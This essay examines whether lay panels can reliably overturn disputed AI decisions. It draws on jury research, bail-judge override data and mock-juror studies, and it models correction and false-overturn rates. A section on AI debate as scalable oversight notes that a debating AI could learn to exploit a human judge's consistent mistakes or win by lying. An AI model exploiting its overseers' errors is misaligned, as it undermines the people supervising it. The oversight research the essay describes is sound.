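# Can lay panels reliably overturn AI decisions? The evidence from jury research

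## Lay panels, disputed AI decisions and how juries are studied

A lay panel is a small group of people without special training in a subject who hear a case and decide it together, the best-known example being the jury. Companies and public agencies are handing more decisions to AI systems, in areas such as credit, hiring and medical cover, and some of the people affected dispute the results. One proposal is to let a lay panel hear both sides and rule on whether the AI decision stands. The panel *overturns* a decision if it finds the decision wrong and replaces it. Researchers who want humans to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves have proposed a similar arrangement, in which two AI systems argue and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner.

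There is little direct evidence on how well lay people would do this job. There is much more evidence on juries, where untrained people also choose between two advocates on a matter that neither side expects them to know much about.

### Kinds of lay panel

*Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly two-thirds of the world's countries use lay people to decide at least some criminal cases. A jury in the strict sense consists entirely of lay people, usually drawn at random from the local population, and reaches its verdict without the judge in the room. The classic jury has twelve members, but many American courts also use juries of six, mainly in civil cases and in some states in criminal ones. Serious criminal cases in the United States require a unanimous verdict, while England and Spain allow non-unanimous verdicts. Most juries give no reasons for their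 verdicts, though Spanish juries must explain theirs, with help from a legally trained clerk.

England and Wales also have lay magistrates, who sit in twos or threes with a legal adviser, conduct trials and pass sentence. Together with professional district judges, they handle about 98% of criminal cases. They volunteer, undergo compulsory training and hear many cases, which makes them quite different from a juror who serves once.

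In a mixed court, lay members and professional judges decide together. Japan seats six citizens with three judges for serious crimes, and the majority must include at least one judge. Votes in mixed courts usually carry equal weight, but in the studies Hans and colleagues reviewed, professional judges dominated the discussion and lay members rarely disagreed with them. Since 2008, South Korea has used juries that only advise the judge, who makes the final decision.

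Anyone setting up a panel for AI disputes would face the same choices. A company could draw five strangers at random for each dispute, or keep a permanent panel of trained volunteers. It could also seat lay members beside an expert, such as a doctor or an engineer, but if mixed courts are any guide, the lay members might simply defer to the expert.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a health insurer's AI system refuses to pay for a patient's treatment on the ground that it is ineffective for the patient's condition. The patient disputes this. Five people with no training in medicine, insurance or computing hear one advocate defend the refusal for the insurer and another argue against it for the patient. An advocate here is a person or an AI system assigned to argue for one side, whether or not that side is right. The five then decide whether the refusal stands. Whether the treatment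 works for such patients is a question of fact, so the panel can get it wrong even if nobody in the room can tell.

### Appeals by the people affected

An internal appeal is the most obvious place for such a panel. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose that organisations let an AI system decide every case and have a person review only the decisions that someone challenges. More commonly, a "human in the loop" checks each output before it takes effect.

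One reason is that expert time is scarce and expensive. Another is that people who intervene at the first stage often make decisions worse, because they are less consistent than algorithms and bring in biased information. An appeal also gives the affected person a voice, and it can bring out facts that the system never had. Psychologists call such a fact, when it is rare but decisive, a "broken-leg cue", after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema without taking into account that he has a broken leg. In the invented case, the cue might be a feature of the patient's illness that the medical trials did not cover.

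Cohen and colleagues also borrow from appeal courts a standard of review, meaning how much weight the reviewer gives to the original decision. When only accuracy is at issue, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs a second look, they suggest that reviewers step in only for clear error, because the system may well be more accurate than they are. When the system may be unfair or may measure the wrong thing, they suggest that reviewers decide afresh and give the original decision no weight. Their example is a hospital algorithm that used past costs as a stand-in for medical need. It recommended less care for Black patients because less had been spent on them at the same level of need. A panel that saw one patient's file would have had little chance of noticing this, so they want reviewers to consider similar cases together.

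This proposal is limited in two ways for lay panels. First, Cohen and colleagues have expert reviewers in mind, and they acknowledge that little evidence directly compares different ways of involving humans. Second, a panel hearing an appeal always learns the AI's answer before forming its own view, because a patient can hardly contest a refusal without revealing it. In two experiments on legal judgments, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people who saw a wrong AI assessment before giving their own view judged less accurately than people who gave their view first.

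The law already gives some people a right to human review. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the exceptions for contracts or consent apply, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would turn the article into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition in principle, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) fears that human intervention would become a formality. The amendments were still a proposal in late October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported that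 the member states had agreed their position but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own.

In the United States, new rules take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027. California will require businesses, with some exceptions, to offer either a way to opt out of automated decisions or an appeal to a human who can overturn them (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law lists insurance among the areas it covers, and California's rules do not. In Colorado, people may ask for "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* explains that the reviewer must be a trained individual with authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The detailed rules were still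 in draft in late October, when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another year to comply. None of these provisions calls for a lay panel, and Colorado's training requirement would make any such panel more like English magistrates and less like one-time jurors.

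### Civil trials over harm

If the patient goes without the treatment, gets worse and sues, a jury may hear the case in the United States, though few other countries use juries for civil claims. A civil jury answers a slightly different question from an appeal panel. It typically decides whether the insurer, or the company that built the system, broke a contract or failed to take reasonable care, whether this caused the harm, and how much money is due. The patient usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. An AI decision can be wrong and yet reasonable on the information available at the time, so a verdict for the insurer does not mean the jury found the treatment useless. The verdict also comes long after the event, and a verdict for the patient awards compensation but does not replace the original decision.

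### Scalable oversight and debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods that people, or weaker AI models, can use to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Developers often train a system by having people rate its behaviour, which works as long as the raters can recognise good behaviour. It fails when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to find.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's answer. In their zero-sum debate game, two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the verdict as a training signal that rewards the system whose answer the human approves. A jury's mistake does damage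 in one case, whereas a debate judge who keeps making the same mistake teaches the system to exploit it. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues would also train a model to predict the human verdicts and let it judge most debates, so a consistent human error could spread to debates that no human reads.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge has to assess only the single line of argument that the systems chose to dispute, not everything in favour of Alaska or Bali. They compare this to the game of Go, where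 a novice cannot assess a master's move but can see who wins when two masters play to the end.

All of this rests on one premise, that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy and training should favour it. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as something to test in each setting, but they do offer a mathematical argument for what debate could achieve. Replace the human with a procedure H that checks a statement quickly and returns 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice may show H one piece of evidence x about a question q, H can settle any question whose answer has a short, checkable proof (the class that computer scientists call NP). If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins only when she has an x that survives every possible reply:

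∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

With perfect play, a debate with more turns can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, as long as the number of turns grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the prime numbers in a huge range. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about thirty rounds.

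People are less dependable than H. *AI safety via debate* lists among its reasons to worry that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. One remedy it suggests is a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, which is close to a lay panel. It also calls legal argument before juries a useful analogy, and says that knowing when such argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates.

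The analogy is imperfect because courtroom advocates argue for the side that hired them, while both systems in the original proposal may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues did assign sides in their first experiment, however, with one honest player and one liar. They reasoned that if an honest player beats every liar, training will produce honest systems.

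Later experiments compared debate with a baseline. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts (2023)* uses consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. If judges do as well under consultancy as under debate, the opponent adds nothing. In the invented case, the five would be in a consultancy if they heard only the insurer's advocate.

### How researchers study juries

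For a long time, policymakers changed the rules of jury trials based on untested intuitions about how jurors reach a verdict, as MacCoun (1989) pointed out in *Experimental Research on Jury Decision-Making*. Real juries deliberate in secret, so much of the research relies on mock juries. Researchers recruit people, show them a staged or written trial and ask for a verdict. Half of the participants, chosen at random, might hear an expert witness for the defence, so that a difference in verdicts between the two halves can be attributed to the expert. No other method isolates causes so well. But nobody goes to prison or loses money on a mock verdict, the trial may last twenty minutes where a real one takes two weeks, and many studies collect individual opinions without any group discussion. A difference in verdicts also shows only that the expert influenced people. Researchers can tell whether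 the expert moved them towards the truth only if they built a right answer into the case. Most of this work also concerns criminal trials, while a dispute with an insurer is more like a civil one.

Judges' questionnaires cover large numbers of ordinary trials with real stakes. In the classic study, which Kalven and Zeisel published in 1966, judges reported what verdict they would have given in cases that a jury in their own court had decided. Judges and juries disagree mostly when the evidence is evenly balanced, and the jury is then more lenient, as Hans and colleagues summarise it. The method cannot show who was right, because judge and jury heard the same witnesses and a convincing liar may have fooled them both.

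Recordings of deliberations are rare because few courts permit them. Arizona allowed researchers to film civil juries deliberating. Recordings show what jurors discuss, which evidence they misremember and whether someone corrects them. They do not show what a silent juror is thinking, and jurors who know they are being filmed may behave better than they otherwise would. Researchers also cannot rerun the same trial with one thing changed.

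Case studies reconstruct a single trial from transcripts and from interviews with jurors and lawyers. They are often the only way to learn how a jury coped with months of technical evidence, which no laboratory study could reproduce. But researchers tend to pick unusually long or controversial trials, so the results are weak evidence of how common a problem is. Jurors also know how the case ended when they are interviewed, and they may describe their deliberations as more orderly than they were.

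## When overturning an AI decision makes things better

A panel that reviews disputed AI decisions can leave a wrong decision in place or overturn a right one. People who call for human review usually worry about the AI's wrong decisions. But if the AI system is right in most of the disputed cases, the panel has more chances to overturn a right decision than to leave a wrong one in place, and it can do more harm than good even if its members judge fairly well.

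### The arithmetic of review

Whether review helps depends on three numbers. The *disputed-case error rate*, e, is the share of disputed AI decisions that are wrong. The *correction rate*, r, is the share of these wrong decisions the panel overturns, and the *false-overturn rate*, f, is the share of correct disputed decisions it overturns. A perfect panel would have r = 1 and f = 0. A panel that tossed a coin would have r = f = 0.5, and one that approved everything would have r = f = 0.

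The disputed-case error rate, e, depends on who complains as well as on how accurate the system is, so it can differ a lot from the system's overall error rate. Suppose the insurer's system in the invented case refuses 1,000 treatments, 50 of them (5%) wrongly. If 30 of those 50 patients complain, along with 70 of the 950 who were rightly refused, the panel sees 100 cases and the system was wrong in 30 of them, so e = 0.30. If patients had no idea which refusals were wrong, they would dispute right and wrong ones at the same rate, and e would be 0.05.

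Of all the disputed cases, a share er are wrong decisions that the panel overturns, and a share (1 − e)f are right decisions that it overturns. The chance that any given overturn is right is therefore

er / (er + (1 − e)f)

The higher this figure, the more reliable the overturn. After the review, the errors that remain are the wrong decisions that the panel left in place plus the right decisions that it overturned. As a share of the disputed cases, they come to

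e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f

This assumes that a case has only two possible outcomes, such as paying for the treatment or refusing, so overturning a wrong decision always produces a right one. A panel that also had to set a sum of money could replace one wrong figure with another.

Without review, the error rate is e. Review lowers it when er > (1 − e)f, that is, when more than half of the overturns are right.

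Now suppose the panel is equally accurate whether the AI decision is right or wrong, and call its accuracy a. Then r = a and f = 1 − a, and the error after review is

e(1 − a) + (1 − e)(1 − a) = 1 − a

Once the panel has the last word, only its mistakes affect the final decisions. Review therefore helps only if the panel's accuracy on the disputed cases, a, is greater than the AI's, 1 − e.

Suppose the five-member panel in the invented case is right three times out of four, so r = 0.75 and f = 0.25. With 100 disputes and e = 0.30, 30 refusals are wrong and 70 are right. On average, the panel overturns 22.5 of the wrong ones and 17.5 of the right ones, so 56% of its overturns are right and the error rate falls from 30% to 25%. If e is only 0.10, the same panel overturns 7.5 wrong refusals and 22.5 right ones. Only 25% of its overturns are then right, and the error rate rises from 10% to 25%,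 because the panel is just as accurate but sees far more right decisions that it could overturn by mistake. The same problem arises in screening for a rare disease, where most positive results are false even if the test is fairly accurate.

A panel can therefore become harmful without getting any worse itself. If the insurer improves its system and e drops from 0.30 to 0.10, a panel that used to help will start to add errors, and its members won't notice any difference.

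### A stricter standard for overturning

An organisation can tell a panel how sure it must be before it overturns a decision, which is easier than making five strangers better judges of medical evidence. A panel that must find a clear error, the standard that Cohen and colleagues borrow from appeal courts, will overturn less often than one that needs only to find the patient's case more convincing. The stricter standard therefore lowers both r and f.

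Suppose the stricter standard lowers r from 0.75 to 0.40 and f from 0.25 to 0.05. With e = 0.30, the panel overturns 12 wrong refusals and 3.5 right ones per 100 disputes. It misses most of the wrong refusals, but 77% of its overturns are right, and the error rate after review is 21.5%, down from 25% under the ordinary standard. The panel's skill is almost the same under both standards by the usual measure in signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes.

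The best standard depends on e:

| Disputed decisions that are wrong (e) | Ordinary standard: overturns that are right | Ordinary standard: error after review | Strict standard: overturns that are right | Strict standard: error after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 25% | 47% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 56% | 25% | 77% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 89% | 32.5% |

If half of the disputed decisions are wrong, the strict standard does worse than the ordinary one because the panel leaves too many wrong decisions in place. If only one in ten is wrong, neither standard reduces the error rate, but the strict one raises it only slightly. In general, review reduces errors when e is greater than f/(r + f). In this example, that threshold is 25% for the ordinary standard and about 11% for the strict one.

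These figures count every error equally, which patients might not accept. A wrong refusal may harm a patient's health, while a wrong overturn makes the insurer pay for a treatment that doesn't work. If a wrong refusal is k times as bad, review is worthwhile when k × er is greater than (1 − e)f. With e = 0.10 and the ordinary standard, the panel breaks even at k = 3. Someone who thinks a wrong refusal is ten times as bad as a needless payment could reasonably want that panel, even though three-quarters of its overturns would be mistakes.

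A strict standard also works only if the panel is more likely to be right when it is more confident. If people are just as confident when they are wrong, requiring more confidence prevents good overturns along with bad ones.

### People checking an AI's answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well non-specialists could check a fallible AI system. In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, a 2023 model, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always. After that they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI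 tools, and gave a final probability. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer without doing any research would have scored 75%. Participants averaged 74% without the list and 73% with it, a difference that could be chance. On average, then, they rejected at least as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers averaged 73%. Two of them got nearly 90%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, but ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held participants back.

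After the research, participants had also become more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, which is worse news for a strict standard. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research was of some use. Their comments suggest that confidence rose because many looked for a contradiction, found none and took this as confirmation, though they often lacked the knowledge to recognise one. One participant, lost in a legal question, accepted the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". The list of research questions didn't help much either. Experts who examined the cases that GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

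An earlier experiment by the same team allows a rough estimate of r and f. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions of the same type, chatting with an older model, GPT-3.5, before giving a final answer. The model itself got three of the four right. Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat, barely better than guessing, and 71% of the time afterwards, still below the model's 75%.

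In the extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's was wrong, so r is about 0.38. Their overall score was 71%, so they must also have rejected roughly 18% of the model's right answers. With r = 0.38, f = 0.18 and e = 0.25, the formulas show that only about 41% of their overturns were right and that the error rate rose from 25% to 29%. At these values of r and f, reviewers reduce errors only if the AI is wrong in about a third of cases or more.

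Even the 72 corrections slightly overstate how well the participants did. In 20 of them, the model switched during the chat to giving arguments for the right answer. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or seems to have clicked the wrong option. In the remaining 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. That took skill, but it would fail against a system whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

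One part of this experiment is more encouraging. Half of the participants read a short AI-written argument for each of the two answers before the chat. They scored 73%, statistically no different from the model, while those who hadn't read the arguments scored 69%, clearly below it. They also did better on the questions that the model got wrong. A panel would always hear both sides, so its situation would be closer to theirs. But they read only one short argument for each answer, and the improvement on the model's wrong answers came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned.

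Bowman and colleagues got more optimistic results in a 2022 experiment, in which people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed 399 of those attempts at factual questions and found that people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. Right answers came after 4.5 messages on average and wrong ones after 5.6. People seem to have answered when they already knew and otherwise trusted the model. That is a sensible way to get a good score, but it wouldn't help a lay panel, which has no special knowledge of the subject.

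These experiments tested people individually. A vote among several people might cancel out some of their individual mistakes, but not a shared tendency to trust the machine. The questions were also deliberately hard, and the models are now more than three years old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so reviewers need to be more accurate to improve on the machine's answers.

### When people and machines do better together

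The result is fairly typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two combined. In more than 95% of the combinations, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a panel would, the shortfall was 0.27.

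However, the effect of combining people with AI depended on which was more accurate alone. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. When people were more accurate, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a research team that used the same set-up for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the combination was 69% accurate. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the combination was 90% accurate.

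The arithmetic only partly explains this. The bird-watchers would have had an error rate of 19% if they had ignored the AI, but they got it down to 10%, presumably because they knew enough about birds to see when the AI was likely to be right. The people reading hotel reviews couldn't tell, and their overrides added errors. So people whose judgement is better than a machine's also tend to know when to use it. A lay panel ruling on whether a cancer treatment works is probably closer to the hotel reviews. It might be closer to the birds if the dispute was about something ordinary people understand well, such as whether a letter was misleading.

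Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average, which is discouraging for an insurer hoping to fix the problem by having its system explain itself. However, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same studies and tentatively links better results to experiments that told participants afterwards whether they had been right. Explanations were associated with gains when participants received this feedback and with losses when they didn't. The comparison is between different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. But if feedback does matter, that is a reason to prefer a standing panel that learns how its past rulings turned out over five strangers who hear only one case.

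People and machines can also be combined without giving either the last word. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers analysed over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases and found that pooled answers from people and AI models were more accurate than those of either group alone. The two made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. But the people studied were medical professionals, and a panel that upholds or overturns a decision doesn't pool its answers with the AI's.

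### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Judges who decide on bail have much more at stake than laboratory participants, and usually much more experience. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason. They overrode about 12% of its release recommendations and more than half of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

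It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because a defendant in jail has no opportunity to miss court or commit a new offence. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the outcomes for people whom lenient judges released to estimate how those whom strict judges detained would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who simply prefers to release more people isn't making an error of prediction. This separated the judge's standard from the judge's skill.

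When judges overrode the algorithm, they raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were no more experienced than their colleagues, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

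The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people.

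This is mixed evidence that a review will bring out a decisive fact the machine lacked, the "broken-leg cue" that Cohen and colleagues hope for. A few judges used such facts well, but most had access to the same facts and did worse with them than without. A panel would have one advantage, because an advocate for the patient would point out the unusual feature of the illness and explain why it matters, whereas the bail judges mostly made up their minds from a written report, before hearings that typically lasted less than five minutes. However, the opposing advocate can stress a vivid but irrelevant detail, and such details swayed the weaker judges even when nobody stressed them.

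How often people override an algorithm depends on more than their skill. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithmic recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. As McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025), the predictions of risk had not changed, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame if things go wrong. Elections seem to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little effect on misconduct. Members of a lay panel have no career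 to protect, so they may feel less need to share the blame with an algorithm. Insurance staff who review their employer's system are in a position more like the judges'.

### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

The fear of blame appears to be justified, at least for doctors. In a civil trial over a medical injury, jurors may have to decide whether a doctor was careless to follow or ignore an AI system's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this question in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system on the dose of a drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from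 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same choice.

Doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose scored highest, at 5.77, and those who rejected it and gave the high dose scored lowest, at 3.87. More surprisingly, doctors who accepted advice to give the high dose scored 5.09, higher than the 4.55 for those who rejected it and gave the standard dose. Participants evidently cared about ordinary medical practice, but they also gave doctors credit for following the AI's advice, even when the advice was unusual and the patient was harmed as a result.

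Part of this may be sound reasoning. If a doctor rejects the advice and the patient is harmed, it is natural to suspect that the advice was right. The effect has also shrunk. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023. Doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose were still rated higher than those who rejected it (5.45 against 4.74), but the gap was less than half as large as before. With the high dose, accepting or rejecting the advice no longer made a difference. The pattern was similar among 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. If anything, the doctors gave the AI's recommendation more weight than lay people did, so deference to AI is not limited to lay people.

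Radiology offers a clearer test, because a scan either shows bleeding or doesn't. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. In every version of the brain bleed case, the radiologist made the same mistake. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

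An AI warning is relevant evidence because it suggests that the bleed was visible. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the system raises false alarms, which most people don't ask about. When the researchers supplied error rates, participants became more forgiving. In the version where the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants learned how often the system's all-clear results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI is nearly perfect.

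Giving similar figures to a panel hearing a dispute would probably make it less deferential. But less deference would raise f as well as r, and whether errors fell would still depend on e and on how well the members can tell a good decision from a bad one.

The same group later tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects how jurors assign fault. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The radiologist looked at the scan either once, after the AI's warning, or twice, before and after it. Nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault for a single reading, against 53% for two, although the conclusion and the injury were identical. The jurors weren't being irrational, because a second look is some sign of care. But a panel has to decide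 whether a decision was *correct*, and the number of times someone looked at the file is a poor guide to that. An insurer could also easily advertise that its reviewers look twice.

Grayson Baird, a co-author, worries that such verdicts teach radiologists not to disagree with AI, because the consequences of disagreeing and being wrong are too severe. Patients would then undergo unnecessary scans and treatment. If so, juries could weaken radiologists' earlier review of AI decisions, even in cases that never reach court.

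As in many mock-jury studies, people read a short description and answered alone, and they heard no rival experts. They were also judging the doctor's conduct, so their answers can't provide values for r or f. The answers still show that lay people treat a machine's output as a standard for judging the human, and a patient who disputes an AI decision has to overcome that tendency.

### Why fairness is a different question

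An organisation might want a panel even if it corrected few mistakes, because people dislike having a machine decide about them. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) examined how much human involvement it takes to remove this objection. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decisions came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. The experiments also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief, according to NJB's seminar notice, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

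In experiments by Chen and colleagues, participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human judge. Adding a human with the final say generally removed the difference, even when the human barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like purely human ones.

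A process that people regard as fair has some value in itself, and it may make them more willing to accept a correct decision. But these ratings don't measure accuracy. If the insurer's panel approved every refusal after a glance at the file, r and f would both be zero and the error rate would stay at e, yet many patients might believe they had received a fair hearing. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing". A company could not detect it by measuring customer satisfaction. It would have to give the panel some cases where the right answer is already known, and count how many wrong decisions and how many right ones the panel overturned.

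## How often juries reach the right verdict

A company can test its panel on cases whose answers it already knows, but researchers can rarely do this with real trials because few disputes with a known answer reach a jury. DNA tests have shown that some juries convicted innocent people, even in death penalty cases. But Spencer (2006) points out in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* that the truth comes out only in unusual cases, so these mistakes can't show how often ordinary juries go wrong.

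It isn't always clear what the right verdict would be. If a guilty defendant goes free because the prosecution had little evidence, the jury has applied the law correctly, yet anyone who knew all the facts would call the verdict wrong. Hans (2025) adds in *Juries Judging Science* that many cases have no single correct verdict, because the outcome depends on which witnesses the jurors believe and how they interpret the facts. Researchers have therefore compared verdicts with the opinions of people who know the case or the subject well, such as trial judges, scholars and doctors.

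### Judges and juries in the same trials

The judges in Kalven and Zeisel's study reported on 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them. In 19%, the judge would have convicted a defendant whom the jury acquitted, and in only 3% the judge would have acquitted a defendant whom the jury convicted. According to Hans, they also found 78% agreement in civil trials, where the disagreements favoured plaintiffs and defendants about equally.

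*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the study with about 300 serious criminal trials held in 2000 and 2001. The researchers asked judges to write down their own verdict before the jury returned, so that the jury's decision would not influence them. Judges and juries agreed in 75% of trials, statistically no different from the earlier figure, and when they disagreed the jury was again usually the more lenient. Agreement varied widely by location, from 89% in Phoenix and 88% in Los Angeles to 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington, DC. Prosecutors and defence lawyers in each place send different cases to trial, so this doesn't prove that Washington's juries were worse.

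These agreement rates are less impressive than they look. Spencer calculates that, because judges and juries both convict most defendants, they would agree 62% of the time even if their verdicts in individual cases were unrelated. Agreement also depends heavily on how clear the evidence is. Spencer cites a reanalysis of some of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, in which judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 cases the judge called clear (91%), but in only 307 of the 516 the judge called close (59%).

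Eisenberg and colleagues think juries require more proof than judges do. Where the judge rated the prosecution's evidence as neither strong nor weak, the jury acquitted 35 defendants whom the judge would have convicted, and convicted ten whom the judge would have acquitted. Kalven and Zeisel also suggested that close evidence "liberates" jurors to follow their own values, as *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) explains. A lay panel might similarly side with a sick patient whenever the medical evidence seemed balanced, which would raise both the correction rate, r, and the false-overturn rate, f.

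### Complex cases

If juries often failed to understand difficult evidence, they would probably disagree with judges more often in complex cases. Kalven and Zeisel did not find this pattern, and neither did Heuer and Penrod in a 1994 study of 160 civil and criminal trials. Eisenberg and colleagues found that judges and juries agreed in 76% of the cases that judges rated as simple and 81% of those they rated as moderately complex. Hans concludes that most disagreements are not caused by juries failing to understand the evidence.

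This finding also supports a broader argument that juries are competent:

1. Jurors misunderstand the evidence more often in complex cases than in simple ones.
2. Some of these misunderstandings lead to wrong verdicts.
3. Judges understand complex cases better, so they disagree with those verdicts.
4. Judges and juries don't disagree more often in complex cases.
5. Misunderstanding therefore rarely leads to wrong verdicts.

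The weakest premise is that judges understand complex evidence much better than jurors. *Judges, Juries, and Scientific Evidence* (Hans, 2011) cites a study in which only about 7% of federal judges had majored in science or technology at college. It also reports a test about DNA evidence, on which judges answered an average of 8.69 of 11 questions correctly and jurors 8.26. If complex evidence confuses both, they may make the same mistake, such as trusting the more confident expert. They would then agree as often as before, but both would be less accurate.

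There is also little evidence about the hardest cases. Judges rated only thirteen of the trials in the 2005 study as highly complex, and they agreed with the jury in seven of them. Jurors rated sixteen trials as highly complex, and judge and jury agreed in thirteen of those. These numbers are too small to show whether agreement falls as cases become more complex. The ratings may also mislead, because someone who misses what is difficult about a case may call it simple.

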